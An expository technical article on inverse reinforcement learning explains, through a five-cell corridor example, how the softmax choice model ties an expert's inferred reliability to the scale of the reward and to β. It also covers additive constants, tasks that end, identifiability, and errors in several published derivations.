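# Reward scale and inferred expert competence in softmax models of choice

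## Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An observer looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations, that would explain the agent's behaviour. The literature calls the agent the "expert", whether or not it is skilled, and calls the observed pairs of situation and action "demonstrations".

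Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, with a programmer supplying the reward and an algorithm searching for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. This suits chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1, but it works much less well for household chores, because nobody knows how to write down the score for a properly cleaned table. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, partly to build agents that could learn from a skilled performer and partly to model how people and animals learn. IRL has since been applied on a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

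Experts make mistakes, so the observer needs a model of how they make them. A very common choice is the softmax rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. If the observer assumes a bigger reward for reaching the same goal, the rule predicts that the expert will choose well more reliably, even though the task is no easier and the best course of action is unchanged. The predictions also depend heavily on β, a multiplier in the rule that many papers treat as a measure of confidence in the expert.

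### A corridor with a goal at one end

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each tick of a clock it steps left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. The cells are the states and the two steps are the actions. A transition function specifies where each action leads from each state. In this corridor the outcome is certain, but in general the function gives probabilities, as for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. The reward is 1 for each tick the agent spends in cell 5 and 0 for each tick elsewhere, so the best plan is to walk to cell 5 and keep stepping right.

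The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Reward that arrives after n ticks is multiplied by γⁿ. States, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for planning when the next state depends only on the present state and action.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in cell 5 forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From cell 3, an agent that steps right can reach the goal in two ticks, for a total of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it steps left first, it needs four ticks, and the total drops to 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56. Each total is an action value, Q*(s,a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The step left still has a value of 6.56 because acting optimally afterwards means turning straight round. The difference between two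 action values in the same state, here about 1.54, is the value gap.

In IRL, the observer knows the corridor, the transitions and γ, sees the steps taken, and must infer where the reward is. Even with perfect demonstrations, the problem has no unique answer. Michini and How point out in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward with the same value in every state makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrations.

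An observer who assumes that the expert is flawless may be unable to infer a goal from behaviour that contains a mistake. Suppose the observer knows that the goal is at one end of the corridor, in cell 1 or cell 5, and watches the expert start in cell 3 and step right, left, right, right. Most onlookers would guess that the goal is cell 5 and that the second step was a slip. But if the goal is cell 5, a flawless expert steps left from cell 4 with probability zero. The probability of the whole walk is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the one slip rules out cell 5 even if it is the true goal. The steps to the right rule out cell 1 in the same way, which leaves the observer with no possible goal.

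Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics under the name "statistical degeneracy". A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. An optimal policy generally picks a single action per state, so it cannot account for two people acting differently in the same situation. The early IRL algorithms looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by some margin. This assumes that the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives, but real demonstrations are often noisy and sometimes bad. The observer needs a model that allows for mistakes and makes those that lose more reward less likely.

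### The softmax rule

The softmax rule does this with one formula. In state s, the expert takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b))

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions b so that the probabilities add up to 1. Many papers call this Boltzmann rationality, after the distribution of the same shape in physics. They also write the multiplier as α, as c or as one over a "temperature".

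At β = 0, all actions are equally likely because every exponential equals 1. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to 1 (shared among any tied actions), as for a flawless expert. Between these extremes, the odds of one action against another are exp(β × value gap). In cell 3 of the corridor, where the value gap is 1.54, the expert steps right 68% of the time at β = 0.5, 82% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 3.

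The formula has several origins, which explain the randomness differently. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom, which says that the relative odds of picking one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows how a slightly stronger version of the axiom leads to the exponential. Suppose that the odds between any two actions depend only on their value gap, through some function ψ. For three actions a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, while the value gaps add, so ψ(x)ψ(y) = ψ(x + y). If better actions are always more likely, the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(x) = exp(βx) with β positive. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two, as in the corridor, many other curves would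 also satisfy the axiom.

Luce's axiom is known to work poorly when options resemble each other. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule puts about 91% of the probability on what is effectively one reply and 9% on the other. The same problem may arise for an expert on a grid with eight directions of travel, several of which make similar progress.

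Economists derived the softmax formula by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. In their random utility models, which go back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, each action's total value includes a random amount that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If these hidden amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the observer sees exactly the softmax frequencies, and β is one over the scale of the hidden amounts. Under this interpretation, a low β means that the observer cannot see much of what determines the choice, and the agent may still be good at choosing.

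*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) traces the softmax rule to reinforcement learning, where it is called Boltzmann exploration. A learner that always took the action that looked best so far might never discover a better one, so programmers have it choose at random with a bias towards high-value actions. IRL researchers borrowed this rule for deliberate exploration and used it to describe a demonstrator's mistakes.

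The derivation closest to this use starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the average value of the expert's choices falls short of the best available value by a fixed amount ε. Many probability distributions meet that condition. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would add an unstated assumption. That distribution is the softmax rule, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The value of β is infinite when there is no shortfall and 0 when the shortfall equals that of choosing uniformly at random. A larger shortfall makes β negative, which describes a chooser who favours bad actions. In cell 3 of the corridor, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27, compared with 0.77 for choosing by coin flip.

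Under this last account, β sounds like a measure of skill, but somebody still has to supply ε, which is an amount of reward, not a percentage. As Pitis notes, no set of axioms determines β either.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the softmax rule the centre of a statistical method. Their expert need not be infallible. It does have to be trying to maximise its reward, as opposed to exploring, and it has to follow a policy that does not change over time. The second assumption lets the observer treat each state-action pair as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities. Writing D for the demonstrations and R for a candidate reward function, Bayes' rule gives

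P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

P(D | R) = Π exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b))

where the product Π runs over all pairs (s,a) in D, and the action values are those of an expert whose reward is R. The prior P(R) holds whatever the observer believed beforehand. The posterior P(R | D) is what the observer should believe after seeing the demonstrations, and P(D) merely makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir describe the multiplier as the "degree of confidence" that the observer has in the expert's ability to choose actions of high value.

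The observer can now infer a likely goal from the corridor walk, because the slip counts against the true goal without ruling it out. With equal priors for the two ends, a reward of 1 at whichever end is the goal, and β = 1, the four steps right, left, right, right have probability 0.088 if the goal is cell 5 and 0.005 if it is cell 1. The posterior probability of cell 5 is therefore about 95%. How much the observer learns depends heavily on β. For the same four steps, the posterior probability of cell 5 is 58% at β = 0.1 and above 99.9% at β = 3.

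Ramachandran and Amir also had reason to compute a distribution over rewards, where earlier methods returned one answer, because quite different rewards can explain the same behaviour. They give a problem with just four states and at least three such rewards, all reasonable. The prior can help to choose among them. For a task with a few goals and many indifferent states, for instance, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the top and bottom of the allowed range.

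They tested the method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert: a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and a planner that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. In both cases the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it produced lost less. The short-sighted planner is the more informative test because its errors are systematic, unlike the random errors that softmax assumes. The method evidently tolerates some mismatch between the assumed mistakes and the real ones. But an algorithm that makes no allowance for mistakes is a fairly weak comparison, and beating it does not show that the fitted probabilities were right.

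In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace the slow sampling procedure of 2007 with a method that can learn from raw images. They keep its likelihood, the softmax rule, which they call the standard model. They connect the approach to Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI system should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. A posterior over rewards is one way to represent that uncertainty, but an overconfident posterior would make the system too certain about those preferences.

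### Many small goals

A single reward function can describe behaviour poorly. If a robot leaves its dock at noon, visits three rooms and returns at one, no simple reward for locations explains why it both left and came back. Michini and How (2012) proposed dividing such demonstrations into pieces and explaining each piece by a subgoal, which gives a positive reward C in one state and zero everywhere else. The corridor's reward has this form, with C = 1. Their model assigns each observed action to one subgoal and assumes that the expert chooses the action by the softmax rule given that subgoal.

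The observer does not know in advance how many subgoals there are, so Michini and How use a Chinese restaurant process, which sorts items into groups without fixing the number of groups. The items are like customers arriving at a restaurant with unlimited tables. The first customer sits anywhere. Each later customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant η. If η = 1 and nine customers are seated, six at one table and three at another, the tenth joins the table of six with probability 6/10, the table of three with probability 3/10, and a new table with probability 1/10. Because customers are more likely to join crowded tables, the process tends to produce a few large groups, but a new group is always possible. The order of arrival does not affect the probability of the final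 seating.

In the subgoal model, the customers are observed actions and each table has a subgoal. The joint probability is the probability of the seating, times a prior probability for each table's subgoal, times the softmax probability of each action given its table's subgoal. The Gibbs sampling algorithm explores possible seatings and subgoals by alternating between two steps. It first reseats each action in turn, favouring tables that are fuller and whose subgoals better explain the action. It then redraws each table's subgoal given the actions now sitting there. To save computation, Michini and How consider only states that the expert visited as possible subgoals.

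Their tests used a grid of 400 cells with walls, and moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time. When the expert visited three subgoals in turn, the sampler found all three. When the expert walked a loop through four subgoals, it found all four, while three standard IRL algorithms never converged on a reward that reproduced the behaviour. The experts always made the best decision for their current subgoal, so the tests reveal little about how well the method works with a fallible one. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes a related model for experts whose aims may differ from one trajectory to the next. It combines softmax experts with a Dirichlet process, the probability model that underlies the restaurant seating.

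The sampler uses the softmax probability to decide whether an odd step is a slip on the way to an existing subgoal or the first sign of a new one. That decision depends on how competent the expert is assumed to be, which two numbers in the subgoal model affect. One is β, which Michini and How, like their predecessors, describe as a degree of confidence in the demonstrator. The other is C, the reward for reaching a subgoal, which they require only to be positive. Changing C from 1 to 100 does not change the goal's location, the shortest path to it or the best action in any state. But the action values grow in proportion to C, and the softmax rule makes choices more certain as those values grow. Šošić and colleagues objected to this in 2018 on the grounds that if β is supposed to express confidence in the expert, the choice of C should not change how good the expert looks.

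## How the size and the zero point of the reward enter the probabilities

In the softmax rule, all the actions in a state share one denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The odds of choosing one action over another are therefore exp(β × value gap), and the log-odds are β times the value gap. Changing the reward affects the predicted choices only if it changes these gaps. With β fixed, widening them makes the expert look more reliable.

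*Showing versus Doing* (2026) models an expert with exp(Q*/λ), which it calls a standard choice. It calls λ an "inverse temperature", but λ is an ordinary temperature because the expert becomes more reliable as λ shrinks. The inverse temperature is β = 1/λ.

### Multiplying the reward

The value of any fixed policy is a sum of rewards, each weighted by a power of the discount factor. If every reward doubles, the sum doubles too. This happens to all policies alike, so the best one stays the best and its value is twice what it was. Writing Q*(s,a | R) for the action value under reward R, and taking any positive number x,

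Q*(s,a | xR) = x Q*(s,a | R)

Multiplying the reward by x also multiplies the value gap by x, so the log-odds become β × x × the original value gap. An expert with reward xR and consistency parameter β therefore has the same choice probabilities in every state as an expert with reward R and parameter xβ.

Šošić and colleagues derive the effect from the statement that action values are linear in the reward. This holds for multiplying the reward by a positive number, but not for adding two rewards together. In the corridor, a step right from cell 3 has a value of 8.1 if only cell 5 gives a reward of 1 per tick, and 6.56 if only cell 1 does. If both cells give the reward, the value is 8.1 rather than the sum, 14.66, because the agent cannot be at both ends at once. Ramachandran and Amir note that the values are linear in the reward only when the policy is fixed.

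With a goal reward of C per tick, the two action values in cell 3 are 8.1C and 6.561C, a gap of 1.539C. At β = 1, the expert steps right with probability 0.538 if C = 0.1, 0.823 if C = 1 and 0.9999998 if C = 10. The modelled expert therefore makes a mistake about once in six steps at C = 1 and almost never at C = 10. Multiplying the reward by x raises the odds of stepping right to the power x, so odds of 4.66 to 1 at C = 1 become 4.8 million to 1 at C = 10.

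A flawless expert would behave identically in all three cases. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a short proof that multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the optimal policy, at least in tasks that never end. This may be why people who are used to ordinary reinforcement learning treat the size of the reward as arbitrary. It usually is arbitrary when the only question is which policy is best.

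The effect of C also depends on how often the agent receives it. In the corridor, the agent can stay in cell 5 and collect C at every tick, so arriving there is worth 10C. If the walk ended on arrival with a single reward of C, the action values in cell 3 would be 0.81C and 0.656C. With a goal reward of 1, the probability of a step right would then be 0.538, the same as with a goal reward of 0.1 in the original corridor. The discount factor also affects the probability. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1 in the original corridor, the gap between the action values is 1.95 and the probability of a step right is 0.875. An observer who uses β = 1 in different tasks may therefore be assuming quite different levels of skill.

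This effect is easy to overlook. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) prove that their sampling algorithm finishes quickly if no reward exceeds some constant divided by N, the number of states. They say that this is not really a restriction, because one can multiply the rewards back up after averaging them without changing the optimal policy. But by then the algorithm has already used the small rewards to interpret the demonstrations. Suppose that there are 1,000 states, γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −0.001 and 0.001. All action values then lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so no two differ by more than 0.02. At β = 1, the model therefore assumes that an expert with two actions picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time, barely more often than chance.

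Setting β to 1,000 would restore the competence implied by rewards of up to 1. However, the proof's upper bound on the number of sampling steps contains the exponential of a term proportional to the product of β, N and the largest reward. If β grows in proportion to N to make up for the small rewards, the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm might still be fast in practice, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

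### Two meanings of confidence in the expert

Increasing either the assumed reward C or β while holding the other fixed means more confidence in the expert. But if the observer chooses C first and then estimates β from behaviour, a larger C produces a smaller estimate of β.

Assumed competence is the probability the model assigns to the best action once β and the reward are fixed. Estimated consistency is the value of β that best fits the demonstrations once the reward is fixed.

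Suppose an observer watches 100 steps from cell 3, and 90 go right. The best-fitting model gives odds of 9 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.197. These must equal β × 1.539C, so β = 1.428/C.

| Goal reward C | Value gap in cell 3 | Probability of a step right at β = 1 | β estimated from 90 right steps in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.538 | 14.28 |
| 1 | 1.539 | 0.823 | 1.428 |
| 10 | 15.39 | 0.9999998 | 0.143 |

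In the third column, β is fixed, so assumed competence rises with C. The last column holds the behaviour fixed instead, and the estimated consistency falls as C rises. The three fitted models are equivalent because the product of β and C is the same in all of them. Each predicts a 90% chance of stepping right from cell 3, 92% from cell 4 and 72% from cell 1.

A low estimate of β is therefore not evidence of a poor expert. Suppose one team assumes C = 1 and estimates β = 1.4, while another assumes C = 10 for a different expert in the same corridor and estimates β = 0.3. The second expert is more reliable, stepping right from cell 3 about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

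β has units. The exponent in the softmax rule must be a pure number, so if action values are in euros, β is in "per euro", and changing to cents divides it by 100. Smith and Peters (2022), in *Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation*, give a real example. Forty people each made 192 choices between a sum of money now, either €10 or €20, and a larger sum up to 122 days later. A softmax model of these choices gave β = 0.43 with values in euros and β = 27.23 with normalised values. The normalisation divided values by the largest delayed reward on offer, which was €38 in the half of the experiment with the €10 option and €76 in the other half. The second estimate is about 63 times the first, which lies between those two divisors, as one would expect from a change of units. The participants had not become 63 times more consistent.

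In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) infer rewards from people's comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour, using a softmax rule. They leave the temperature out of most of their work because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature. They note an exception when the learning objective contains another term that depends on the reward, since scaling the reward changes that term and changing the temperature does not. A Bayesian prior on the reward has a similar effect. The pairs (10R, β) and (R, 10β) explain demonstrations equally well, but a prior that allows only rewards between −1 and 1 may rule out 10R.

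Without such extra information, the choices determine only the product of β and the reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the intuition that a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

Šošić and colleagues are right that anyone who raises the goal reward must readjust β to keep the same model of the expert. They add that the softmax model has no reference level for the expert's uncertainty across different scenarios. An observer who believes the expert chooses correctly nine times out of ten must work out the value gaps before turning that belief into a value of β.

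### Adding a constant

Raising the reward in cell 5 of the corridor from 1 to 2 and leaving the other cells at 0 rescales the reward. Every reward doubles, since twice 0 is still 0. The gap in cell 3 also doubles, to 3.078, and the probability of a step right rises from 0.823 to 0.956.

Adding 1 to the reward in every cell gives rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The agent now collects an extra 1 at every tick whatever it does, which adds 10 to the value of every action. In cell 3, the action values rise from 8.1 and 6.561 to 18.1 and 16.561, so the gap is still 1.539 and the probability is still 0.823.

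Adding a constant y to the reward in every state adds y/(1 − γ) to every action value. This multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in the softmax rule by exp(β y/(1 − γ)), so the factor cancels.

Šošić and colleagues get this case wrong. After describing the problem of scale, they write that the same problem occurs when the agent receives an additional constant reward at all states. Yet the proof of their own Proposition 1 uses the identity

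Q*(s,a | xR + y) = x Q*(s,a | R) + y/(1 − γ)

With x = 1, the only change is the last term, which is the same for every action, so the softmax probabilities do not change. The softmax rule therefore already satisfies their intuition that a constant reward carries no information about the task and should not affect the choice of actions.

The error does little damage to their wider argument. They wanted a model that stays the same under any affine transformation of the reward, from R to xR + y with x positive, and rescaling the action values in each state achieves that. But the error makes the softmax rule look worse than it is, because only the factor x needed a remedy. Someone who believed the original claim might also adjust β after adding a constant, which would introduce an error.

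The softmax rule is defined partly by its insensitivity to added constants. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, derives the rule, which economists call "logit", from four assumptions about choice. One is Luce's axiom, and another is that adding the same amount to every option's utility does not change the choice probabilities. Together these two make the logarithm of each option's weight a linear function of its utility. The other two exclude effects of labelling and effects of other options' utilities on the odds between two options. Pitis's derivation similarly assumed that the odds depend only on the value gap. Breitmoser reviews behavioural experiments and concludes that people's choices seem compatible with the assumption about added constants. The axioms make the zero point irrelevant, but they leave the multiplier free and so do not determine the right scale.

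*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies every change of reward that leaves a softmax expert's behaviour the same when β is known. There are two kinds, which can be combined. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The second, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only the first subtraction remains, and every action value in state s falls by Φ(s). The fall can differ between states, but it is the same for all actions in any one state, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

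Adding a uniform constant to the reward is a special case of potential shaping, which leaves a softmax expert's behaviour unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, each move earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number other than 1 does change the behaviour, provided the expert has a choice between actions of different value. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) reaches the matching result that even after centring the reward in each state, which removes any constant, one can identify only the reward divided by the temperature.

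### Tasks that end

A constant added to the reward cancels only if every course of action collects it equally often. This may not hold in a task that ends, because the agent may be able to choose how many steps to take. Suppose a building has one exit and two routes to it, one of two steps and one of four, with no discounting and no reward for leaving or along the way. Both routes are worth 0, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding −1 to each step makes the routes worth −2 and −4, and at β = 1 the expert takes the short one with probability 0.881. Adding +1 instead makes them worth 2 and 4, and that probability becomes 0.119.

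In this building, the constant is the only reason to choose one route over the other. A reward of −1 per step is a common way to make an agent finish quickly. Knox and colleagues confirm that, in general, adding a constant to the reward can change which policies are optimal when episodes can end after different numbers of steps, but not when they all have the same length or go on forever.

The corridor illustrates both cases. Subtract 1 from the reward in every cell, so that cells 1 to 4 give −1 and cell 5 gives 0. An agent in cell 3 that steps right immediately receives −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 before it reaches cell 5, and one that steps left first receives −3.439. The gap is 1.539, as before. But a programmer would write the same rewards for a task that ends at cell 5, with −1 per tick until the agent gets there. Ending an episode is equivalent to moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever.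 The constant cancels if it applies in that state too, but changes how attractive the end is if it applies only before the end.

An additive constant in the reward can cause trouble when the data don't determine it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a function learned from people's comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Adding a constant to this function does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. If somebody then uses the function as a reward in a task with episodes of varying length, the zero point can determine whether finishing is good or bad. One remedy is to make the end state lead back to itself forever with a reward of 0, which gives the other rewards a fixed point of comparison.

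Skalse and colleagues define potential shaping so that every terminal state has a potential of 0. If all other states have a potential of −10, as before, an ordinary move still earns an extra 1, but the final move earns an extra 10 because it leads to a state with potential 0. This larger final reward makes up for the extra rewards of 1 that the agent gives up by ending the task. A two-step route earns an extra 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a four-step route earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10, which is also 10. Adding 1 to every step without the larger final reward changes the task.

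*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same problem for programmers who add potentials to speed up learning. If an episode ends after n steps in state s_n, a term γⁿΦ(s_n) remains in the total reward. This term depends on where the episode ends and how long it lasts, so it can change the best policy unless Φ(s_n) is 0.

### The denominator in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

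A constant can also matter because of an error in the formula. The denominator of the softmax likelihood depends on the candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir write only Z for the denominator in 2007, and when they come to the posterior they merge it with the other normalising factors into a single constant Z′:

P(R | D) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σ Q*(s,a)) P(R)

where the sum runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs. They explain that their sampler does not need Z′, because it only compares the probabilities of two candidate rewards. That would be fine if Z′ were the same for both candidates. But the softmax denominators are generally different, so they do not cancel. The proof of fast sampling discussed above leaves them out in the same way.

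Adding 1 to the reward in every state raises each action value by 10 when γ = 0.9. If we take the printed formula literally, at β = 1 this multiplies the unnormalised posterior by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for every observed step, although the new reward predicts exactly the same behaviour.

The formula can even favour a reward that explains nothing. Take the walk right, left, right, right from cell 3, with β = 1 and two equally likely candidate rewards. Under the first, cell 5 has reward 1 and the other cells have reward 0. Under the second, every cell has reward 1. The action values of the four steps add up to 8.1 + 7.29 + 8.1 + 9 = 32.49 under the first reward and 40 under the second, so the printed formula makes the second e^7.51, or about 1,800, times more probable. With the full denominators, the first reward gives the walk the same probability as before, 0.088. The second makes left and right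 equally likely at each step, which gives the walk a probability of 0.0625. The full formula therefore correctly favours the reward at cell 5, but only by a factor of 1.4, because one of the four steps was a slip.

If the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, the printed posterior always peaks at the reward function that equals Rmax in every state, regardless of what the expert did. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments recovered fairly accurate rewards, which would be hard to explain if their program had worked this way, so the problem may lie only in the notation and the proof. *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) repeats the same posterior with a bare 1/Z in front, although the method it proposes uses a neural network instead. Anyone who writes a program from either paper needs to restore the denominator.

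### Ratios instead of differences

The softmax rule is not the only one that satisfies Luce's axiom. Under the ratio rule, which Breitmoser lists as "strict utility", the probability of an option is proportional to its value raised to some power λ:

P(a | s) = Q*(s,a)^λ / Σ_b Q*(s,b)^λ

In cell 3 of the corridor, with λ = 1, the expert steps right with probability 8.1C / (8.1C + 6.561C) = 0.552 for any positive C, because C cancels. The exponent λ has no units, so fitting it to 90 right steps in 100 gives λ = 10.4 whether C is 0.1, 1 or 10.

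*Absolutely relative or relatively absolute* (2014) discusses a similar distinction in models of the brain. In some models of decision-making, the decision depends on the difference between two inputs. In others, the brain divides each input by the sum of all of them, which keeps their ratios but discards their absolute sizes. Neuroscientists have proposed this division as a basic operation at all levels of brain function.

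The ratio rule is unaffected by the scale of the reward but sensitive to added constants. Adding 1 to the reward in every cell changes the action values to 18.1 and 16.561 and lowers the probability of a step right from 0.552 to 0.522. A larger constant would bring it closer to one half. Since Q^λ = exp(λ ln Q), the ratio rule is a softmax rule applied to the logarithms of the action values. Multiplying the values by x adds ln x to every logarithm, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

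Negative values are a more serious problem, because the ratio rule needs a meaningful zero with all action values above it. Subtracting 1 from the reward in every cell changes the action values in cell 3 to −1.9 and −3.439. With λ = 1, the ratio rule then gives the better step a probability of 1.9/5.339, or 36%, so under the model, the expert walks away from the goal more often than towards it.

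## What demonstrations can reveal about reward and skill

The softmax rule depends only on the product of β and the action values, so the pairs (R, β) and (kR, β/k) predict the same choice probabilities for any positive k. Demonstrations are draws from these probabilities, so even an unlimited number of them cannot distinguish the two pairs. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model. The product of β and the size of the reward is identifiable from a softmax expert's behaviour, but neither is identifiable on its own.

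### The maximum-entropy version

Many IRL methods use a variant of the softmax rule in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. At each tick the bonus is the entropy of the expert's choice, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, multiplied by a weight of 1/β. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over "soft" action values that allow for the expert's own future randomness:

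Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R + γ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′,b)) ]

where E is an average over the possible next states s′. This time β also affects the values themselves. If the reward becomes kR and β becomes β/k, then k Q_soft solves the new equation, because the products inside the exponentials stay the same and the factor 1/β becomes k/β. The equation has only one solution, so the soft values grow by exactly k and the choice probabilities do not change. In terms of the temperature 1/β, one has to multiply the reward and the temperature by the same number.

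Multiplying the reward without changing β does not multiply the soft values by the same factor. In the corridor with C = 1 and β = 1, the soft values of the two steps from cell 3 differ by 1.642, and the expert steps right with probability 0.838. With C = 10 and β = 1, they differ by 15.39, less than ten times as much, because the bonus matters less when rewards are larger. With C = 10 and β = 0.1, the difference is 16.42, and the probability is again 0.838.

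*Blind Inverse Game Theory* derives the same ambiguity for two players with opposed interests, each of whom responds to the other by a softmax rule. Observing the second player does not resolve the ambiguity, because the same payoffs and temperature enter both players' choices, and multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by k leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Earlier methods for such games avoided the problem by assuming the analyst knows the temperature.

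### What remains uncertain when β is known

Even an observer who knows β cannot determine the reward completely, because some changes to the reward do not affect the expert's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues identify two such changes, potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. They prove that exactly these two changes also leave a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour unchanged.

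Suppose a robot's step succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. The step is worth 0.7 on average if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, 0.7 for either outcome, or 0 for success and 7/3 for failure. An observer cannot tell from the robot's behaviour which of these rewards it has. But if a drier floor raises the success rate to 90%, the step is worth 0.9, 0.7 or 0.23, depending on which reward the observer inferred. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward may therefore lead to the wrong policy after any change in the transition function, however small.

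The reward is much less ambiguous in the corridor. Each step has only one possible outcome, so no reward can be moved between outcomes. Rewards depend only on the current cell, so potential shaping must add the same amount whichever way the agent steps. In cell 3, this requires cells 2 and 4 to have the same potential. Similar conditions in the other cells make all five potentials equal, so shaping only adds a constant. Unlimited demonstrations would therefore determine the reward in every cell up to that constant if β were known, but only up to an affine transformation if it were not.

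### Assuming the wrong β

Skalse and Abate also study what happens when the observer's model of the expert is wrong. One of their tests is whether the reward inferred from unlimited data still ranks all policies in the right order. They prove that the softmax and maximum-entropy models both pass this test if the only error is in β, and fail it for every other kind of error.

The expert's true β may depend on the reward function, as it would for someone who concentrates harder on important tasks, but β must be the same in every state of a given task.

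If the observer only wants to find the best policy, the expert's behavior can depart further from the ordinary softmax model. The expert just has to take every action with some positive probability and be most likely to take the best action in each state. An expert who is careful in some states and careless in others meets these conditions. But even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition function can produce a reward with the wrong best policy.

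The corridor shows why a wrong β can be harmless. Suppose the expert in cell 3 steps right 90% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers C = 1.428, and one who assumes β = 5 infers C = 0.286. Both conclude that the best plan is to walk to cell 5 and stay there. This also holds with limited data, because if rewards can be any size, changing β only rescales the reward that best fits any set of demonstrations.

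Skalse and Abate prove that a model of choice is useless if it ignores the size of the reward and is also continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Such a model predicts the same behaviour for every reward. As any reward shrinks towards zero, the predicted behaviour must stay the same, because the model ignores size. By continuity, it must then equal the behaviour predicted for a reward of zero everywhere. A useful model that ignores size must therefore be discontinuous somewhere. The ratio rule, for example, is discontinuous at C = 0, where the formula becomes 0/0.

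### When the size of the reward is fixed

Skalse and colleagues' general criterion is that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The corridor meets this criterion when the observer leaves C free and only wants a policy. A wrong β can do harm when something else fixes or limits the size of the reward.

The same expert steps right from cell 3 in 90% of cases. If an observer sets β = 1 and considers only single goals with a reward of at most 1, the model cannot predict this rate. It would require C = 1.428, but the cap on reward limits C to 1, where the predicted probability of a step right is 82.3%. If 90 of 100 steps go right, the data are about ten times more probable at C = 1.428 than at C = 1. After 1,000 steps in the same proportion, they are more than 10 billion times more probable, but the best permitted fit still predicts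 82.3%.

A more flexible model may make up the difference by inferring rewards that the expert does not have. If the observer allows a reward between 0 and 1 in each cell and sees only steps from cell 3, the best fit puts a reward of 1 in cell 4 as well as cell 5. This widens the value gap to 1.71 and raises the prediction to 84.7%, even though the expert does not care about cell 4.

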